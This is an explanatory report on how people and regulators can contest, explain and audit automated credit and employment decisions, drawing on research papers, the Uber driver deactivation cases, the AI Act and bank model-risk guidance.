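Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence warrant reversing a decision: wrong input data, disagreement between equally good models, and important facts the model left out.

The clearest ground for challenging a decision is that it was based on wrong data. If the lender's model is correct, the applicant can prove their true data, and the model gives a different decision for those data, then the original decision was wrong. The lender can reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model. In the example, the applicant needs a bank statement showing debts of €4,000 and a new run of the model that gives a score of 62. Had the true debt been €6,000, the record would still have been wrong, but the correct score would have been 58 and the refusal would have stood. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access, the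 ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, so that they can find out whether an error affected the decision.

Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting weights. They perform equally well overall, but 60 refuse a certain applicant and 40 approve. Only one answer can be right given the data, so either 60 or 40 of the models are wrong about this person. In general,

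chance that a model from this process is wrong about the person ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

which is 40% here. But this is not the chance that the lender's refusal was wrong. If refusing is correct, all 60 models that refused got it right, including the one the lender used. The figure shows that the training process is unreliable for this applicant, which seems a better reason for a careful second look than for automatic approval.

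Freiesleben and colleagues reply, in effect, that equally well-supported models are equally credible unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own. They want lenders to tell applicants how much the models disagree about them. The lender should choose the comparison models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, so that it cannot pick models that agree with its own. It should also use enough models, because a small sample tends to understate the disagreement and a sample of one shows none.

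The third kind, which they call *overruling evidence*, consists of facts the model has no input for. A student accused of cheating could show the professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The example applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender makes the best possible use of its information, more information never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person. Nobody can observe in advance whether someone will repay, so overruling evidence is often the closest an applicant can get to showing that the lender misjudged them.

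However, the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so it cannot just run the application again. The applicant has to argue that the fact raises their chance of repaying enough to change the decision, and the two sides have to negotiate. People who argue well and keep good records will probably do better than others with equally strong cases.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this, because it lets them state their view and obtain meaningful information. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that what-if access could expose trade secrets. But they think a lender that cannot support people in contesting a decision should perhaps not automate it. They also assume that both sides want the right outcome, and leave open who should supply the evidence when one side does not.

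### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote worry about what Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking", in which a deployer gives only the true counterfactuals that suit its interests. For example, a rejected job applicant might be told only that a doctorate would have got them an interview.

Requiring deployers to disclose every relevant counterfactual would be impractical. A model might still reject an applicant if they were white, or if they were a man, but accept them if they were a white man, so an investigator has to test combinations too. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three counterfactuals, and five give 31.

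Which counterfactual helps also depends on the person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue and is right 95% of the time. It puts a man called Yaojun at high risk, and a counterfactual shows that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he is probably among the 5% the model gets wrong. He can make that argument only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

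They therefore propose that affected people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the law. The applicant in the example could ask what would have happened with debts of €4,000, and one query would show that the lender would have approved the loan. That works only if the applicant already suspects the debt figure. Someone who suspected age discrimination would use the query on age instead. A case worker could avoid this by first comparing the file with the applicant's own records.

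Queries have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote have not tested the scheme, and they present it as one option whose drawbacks may prove too great. They also warn that people who understand a model can learn to game it, and that already privileged people are best placed to do so.

### Who has to answer

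A proven error changes nothing unless somebody can demand an answer from the lender and impose a consequence if the answer is inadequate. A refused applicant can question the lender but needs a court or a public authority to penalize it.

Edwards and Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that the search for a right to explanation might encourage a "transparency fallacy". In a follow-up paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), they describe this as an illusion of remedy and say that individual rights in privacy law have "historically unreasonably burdened the average data subject". The affected person has to find out about the decision, ask for an explanation, understand it, gather evidence and pursue the claim. If 20 people have a good case and half of those remaining give up at each of four such steps, about one finishes. People with the least time, money and education are the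 most likely to give up.

Sometimes people cannot tell whether they have a claim. The GDPR has stricter rules for automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race. But as *Slave to the Algorithm?* points out, someone may need an explanation to learn that a system used race, and may have to show that it did before they can claim an explanation. The article gives the example of a 2013 study by the security researcher Latanya Sweeney, who found that on one website, names associated with Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. The harm fell on a whole group, and an individual reader would not have seen the pattern.

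Edwards and Veale still think individual rights deserve "a firm place in the toolbox", alongside measures such as impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Against critics who would go further, Huang and Grote argue that replacing individual rights with expert oversight takes away people's agency. *Enabling contestation* similarly argues that letting people contest decisions respects their dignity as well as correcting errors.

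Another, practical reason to keep individual rights is that often only the affected person knows the fact that would reverse the decision. An auditor who compares approval rates across thousands of applicants will not discover that one of them owes €4,000 instead of the €8,000 on record. But affected people need not do all the work, since the lender can show them its record without being asked, and an organisation can bring a claim for many people at once.

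### Uber's deactivated drivers

A long dispute between Uber and its drivers shows how much can go wrong after people win a right to an explanation. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts, so they could no longer earn money through its app. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* reports that Uber sent drivers a notice accusing them of fraud.

Some drivers won a reversal without any explanation. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that an Amsterdam court ruled against Uber after the company did not appear. Uber called the ruling an automatic default judgment, but the drivers' lawyer said he had told the company about the case in advance. Uber also said that the same court ruled in its favour on similar issues weeks later.

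Four other drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, sued Uber for information about why it had deactivated them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in their favour. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court did not let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

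The drivers had sued for information, so the judgment entitled them to an explanation, not to the return of their accounts. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the judge suggested Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. Workers may also see too little of a platform's data processing to know what to ask for, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

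The largest penalty came from the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that no human had taken part when Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The decision concerned events between 2018 and 2022, when, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they had flagged and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber says it will appeal.

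So the explanation the drivers fought for neither got the six reinstated nor led to the fine. Their lawsuit did establish that a company still has a duty to explain decisions that its employees approved without really examining them. It depended on organisations with the money and expertise to pursue it for years. One of them, Worker Info Exchange, is now leading a claim relating to about 241,000 drivers over how Uber's algorithm sets pay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber rejects the allegations. If the collective claim succeeds, drivers could benefit without each having to obtain and understand an explanation of their own pay.

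## How regulators use and check explanations

The Dutch authority's case against Uber was about how the company deactivated drivers in general, not why any one driver lost their account. An affected person can often judge a decision from one explanation, but an authority needs evidence about the whole system. It also needs to test that evidence without relying on the organisation it is investigating.

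Suppose the imaginary lender sends 1,000 refused applicants letters with the correct figures and a true counterfactual. Each applicant can check their own letter, but a regulator with all 1,000 letters could not tell whether the lender refuses young people more often than older people who are equally likely to repay, because the letters don't give ages or cover approved applicants. The regulator also could not tell how often the score is wrong, or whether the lender ever tested a rule without the address bonus.

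### What the AI Act requires providers to document

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to produce much of this evidence.

Article 11 covers technical documentation, which is meant for authorities. The provider must write it before selling the system or putting it into use, and must keep it up to date. Among other things, it must include:

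- the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and the main design choices with the reasons for them
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected them
- test results, including accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects
- the arrangements for human oversight

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so Article 13 arguably does not oblige a provider to build in a method such as SHAP.

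Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, which explanations alone often fail to prevent.

These three articles mainly bind the provider. Under a separate article, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

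Providers of hiring and credit systems assess for themselves whether they meet these requirements, and no outside body has to confirm it first, so the documentation is the provider's own account. Authorities can demand the documentation and the training data, as well as the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

### What bank supervisors accept

Bank supervisors have more experience with this problem. They treat it as part of *model risk*, the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the guidelines on model risk in five countries. Few of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but many of their requirements assume it. For example, directors must understand models well enough to question them, and independent reviewers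 must judge whether a model's design makes sense.

The guidelines also require more checks on riskier models, and they treat more complex models as riskier. As a result, a model too complex for anyone to explain is subject to the most requirements that depend on explaining it.

The table shows how four authorities handle this.

| Authority | Status of its rules | What it accepts when a bank cannot fully explain a model |
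|---|---|---|
| Canada's OSFI | Guideline, in effect from May 2027 | Other controls, or a justification for using the model despite known weaknesses |
| US federal bank agencies | Non-binding guidance, April 2026 | Comparison with other models and with real outcomes |
| Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority | Principles, May 2023 | A higher complexity rating, which brings more intensive checks |
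| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates | Standards, November 2022 | No use of an outside supplier's model that the bank does not fully understand |

OSFI, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, published its final *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model. Under the guideline, how much explanation a model needs depends on its purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. Someone independent of the developers must check that the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

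A bank can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the model's "stakeholder group" justifies using it anyway. OSFI counts a model's developers and users as stakeholders, so the people who most want the model may write the justification. A person or committee with the authority to approve models still has to accept the justification.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When evaluating the theory behind a model is not practical, a bank may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC, one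 of the three agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance doesn't relax a lender's duty to applicants. A bank may persuade its examiners by showing that a model predicts defaults better than competing models, but Regulation B still requires the bank to give each refused applicant specific and accurate reasons.

It also leaves out generative AI, such as language models. Examiners still ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own guide. It lists questions and documents that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). An OCC framework for examiners (2026) covers uses of AI including credit decisions, and has sections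 on testing, documentation and auditability.

The British authority defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It expects banks to tell users about a model's merits and limitations, which is difficult when the bank does not know them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half of the firms in a 2024 British survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies.

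### Exceptions for models that perform better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that banning every model a bank cannot fully explain would sacrifice useful technology. They would first make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in varied scenarios. Rudin similarly proposes that organisations report the accuracy of interpretable methods before they introduce a black box.

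If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the usual standard. The bank would have to monitor the model's outputs, test often whether they stay stable, and strengthen human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" could stop the model in extreme conditions. If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

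They suggest tighter limits for models that calculate *regulatory capital*, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank can save money if such a model underestimates its risks. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or impose a stricter *output floor*, a minimum based on the result of a standard method. If the standard method requires €100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must have at least €80 million, whatever its own model calculates. The floor limits the damage from undetected errors even if nobody understands the model.

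Refused applicants get no such protection, because both the Canadian and the American rules define model risk in terms of financial harm to the bank. Wrongly refusing a few hundred good borrowers may cost a large bank very little. OSFI tells banks to consider biased outcomes and effects on customers, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the existing guidelines did not explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to the customers its models affect. A supervisor's approval of a model is therefore weak evidence that the model treats applicants fairly.

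### When an interested party writes the explanation

These authorities all get most of their information from the organisation they are checking. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many of the legal purposes they are meant to serve.

The incentives for explaining a decision differ between cooperative and adversarial situations. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer usually wants what the doctors using it want, so it has good reason to choose the most helpful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial situation and would rather give an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

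A human witness may also have reasons to mislead, but a court can ask what really happened. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output that an expert could uncover. There are only various ways to summarise its behaviour, and several of them are equally defensible. The bank can therefore pick the summary that suits it without stating anything false. It has four main choices:

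- *The method*, such as LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search.
- *The settings*, such as how LIME weights nearby cases or how a counterfactual search measures distance. With a common type of model trained on German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
- *The model.* Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
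- *The baseline.* In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with their own group moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another.

Honest analysts also have to choose among possible explanations, but an interested party can see the alternatives before choosing one, while the applicant sees only the explanation that party chose.

A convincing explanation is not evidence that a model works. Bordt and colleagues trained one model that detected breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same type on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Günther and colleagues cite several studies showing that explanations can also be deliberately designed to make a harmful model look harmless.

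A regulator could limit the choice of explanations by fixing the method and the baseline in advance. The American commentary on credit scoring already does this in part by naming two comparison groups. A lender that must use the same procedure for everyone can't choose the most convenient reason for each applicant. But it can still choose among equally accurate models, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that a reasonable choice is wrong.

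They also point out that people have more reason to be truthful when they expect to deal with each other again and can test what they are told. An applicant often asks a lender for an explanation only once, while a supervisor comes back and can compare this year's account with last year's. The conflict of interest is therefore less damaging in supervision than in a refusal letter, provided the supervisor tests the explanations it receives.

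### Testing the model instead of the explanation

An examiner needs to be able to run the model to check whether an explanation is related to it at all. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can do this should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model for problems such as discrimination. The examiner should design the tests and choose the test cases so that the bank cannot influence them. An examiner who also had the source code and training data could retrain the model or try other settings, but still could not identify a single correct explanation.

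This is good advice for an examiner who wants to know whether a model discriminates, but it is less useful to an authority that enforces the right to an explanation. The European court requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so somebody has to check the letters as well as the model, because a company can use a fair model and still send letters that explain its decisions falsely.

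A letter is much easier to check if it states what the model would do in a specified case. If the example lender writes that it would have approved the loan had the applicant's debts been €5,000, the examiner can change that figure and run the model once. To check that income contributed −5 points, the examiner needs the baseline, the type of SHAP calculation and, for a large model, a tolerance for random sampling. Authorities that want explanations they can verify should therefore prefer statements about specified cases, although a lender can still choose the true statement that suits it best.

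Bordt and colleagues think the only way to remove all discretion from deployers is to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research testing interpretable models in adversarial situations.

### How many explanations an auditor needs

Running the model requires the organisation's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much an auditor could find out without running the model. Their auditor sees only the data, decision and explanation for each person in a random sample. A group of refused applicants who pooled their letters would be in much the same position.

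An explanation here consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the decisions inside it. In the example applicant's anchor, the region contains everyone with an income of at most €30,000 and debts of at least €8,000, and the rule is that the lender refuses them all. The auditor looks for other people in the sample who fall inside the region. If the lender approved many of them, the explanation is false. If the sample contains nobody else in the region, the auditor cannot check the explanation.

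The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are bad, where a bad explanation is one whose rule is wrong for more than a chosen fraction of the people in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the auditor may fail if the number of people in the sample is at most

c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

- λ (lambda) is the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation uses.
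- ε (epsilon) is the error that the auditor is willing to tolerate.
- c and k are fixed positive numbers.

When ε is small, the power of λ is close to 1, so the number is roughly proportional to 1/λ. With a sample this small, whatever method the auditor uses, some combination of model and explanations will make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time. The paper also gives an auditing procedure that succeeds with a larger sample, whose size also grows in proportion to 1/λ. Halving the smallest region therefore roughly doubles the number of people the auditor needs.

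If an anchor covers 20% of applicants, an auditor can test it on about 200 people in a sample of 1,000. If it covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs a sample of about ten million to find ten people it covers.

Regions can easily become that small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg gave a simple example in which the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Any linear explanation, like those of LIME, for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in nine with three inputs and one in about 1.2 billion with twenty.

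Real credit data do not lie on spheres, and the general bound describes the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check anchors for tables with few inputs. The Lending Club anchors, which covered a sizeable share of new loans, would probably be among the easier ones to audit. The results don't cover SHAP, which is harder to audit in this way because a SHAP value specifies neither a region nor a rule for other people.

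Passing the audit is only a minimum requirement. An explanation can correctly predict the decisions in its region and still mislead people, for example by leaving out a fact that would have given them grounds to object.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for models with many inputs, people who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are true. They think the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model, but they leave open how much access is enough. Permission to run the model would help a lot, because the auditor could make up applicants with similar inputs instead of waiting for real ones. These applicants would have to be realistic, since the model's behaviour in impossible cases affects nobody.

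### Explanations compared with other tools

An authority with access to a model can use several other tools, and each one detects some problems that the others tend to miss.

| Tool | What it is best at detecting | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations sent to affected people | Wrong facts about a person | Patterns across groups, and anything the sender leaves out |
| Outcome tests | Unequal results, even if no input names the group | The cause, and unequal treatment that cancels out on average |
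| Access to the model and its training data | Faulty rules and flawed data, before they cause harm | Mistakes in how people use the model |
| Logs | Use of the wrong version, unapproved uses, and human reviews that change nothing | Wrong data that look normal |
| Incident records | Harm that nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

Outcome tests compare decisions across groups. An examiner might compare approval rates for men and women, or the share of good borrowers the lender refuses in each group. The second comparison is harder because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. Both can reveal that a model uses shopping habits as a stand-in for race, which would not be obvious from an explanation that lists shopping habits as a reason.

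A model can also treat people differently even when it gives them the same outcome. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one of them more for debt.

Suppose a lender uses these two rules, with amounts in thousands of euros and a pass mark of 60:

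- group A: score = 40 + income − 2 × debt
- group B: score = 50 + income − 3 × debt

An applicant with an income of €40,000 and debts of €10,000 scores 60 under both formulas. With an income of €44,000 and debts of €12,000, they would score 60 in group A and 58 in group B, and the lender would refuse them only in group B. People in group B with small debts score higher than they would in group A, so the two groups could still have equal approval rates. An examiner could find the problem by reading the formulas, or by switching the group for applicants with a wide range of debts.

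Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Such explanations can still help an examiner decide what to test. If they suggest that debt matters more for one group, the examiner can vary debt and check whether the model's output changes more for that group.

Access to the model does not show how people used it. A log of how often Uber's reviewers reversed its fraud system, and how long they spent on each case, might have shown that the company's human reviews were little more than symbolic, but no analysis of the model could have. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, banks must also record each significant model's version, approved uses, known limitations and latest review. An examiner can compare these records with the log of a disputed decision and find, for example, that the bank had approved the model only for credit cards but used it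 for car loans. But no log, outcome test or formula would expose the wrong debt in the example applicant's file, which only the applicant could recognise.

Incident records depend on somebody recognising a failure. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one until someone investigates. Complaints can reveal some of these missed failures, and an examiner could use a cluster of complaints about the same input to decide where to look.

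This work requires skilled staff. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will have to train staff to understand what banks send them, and that even interpretable models can be hard to follow. Bordt and colleagues add that an outsider may find it practically impossible to retrain a system built by a large team, and that documentation may then give only an appearance of objectivity. An authority with few specialists could start with outcome tests, which take relatively little work to repeat across many lenders, and seek full access to the model only when a lender's results or the complaints about it look suspicious.
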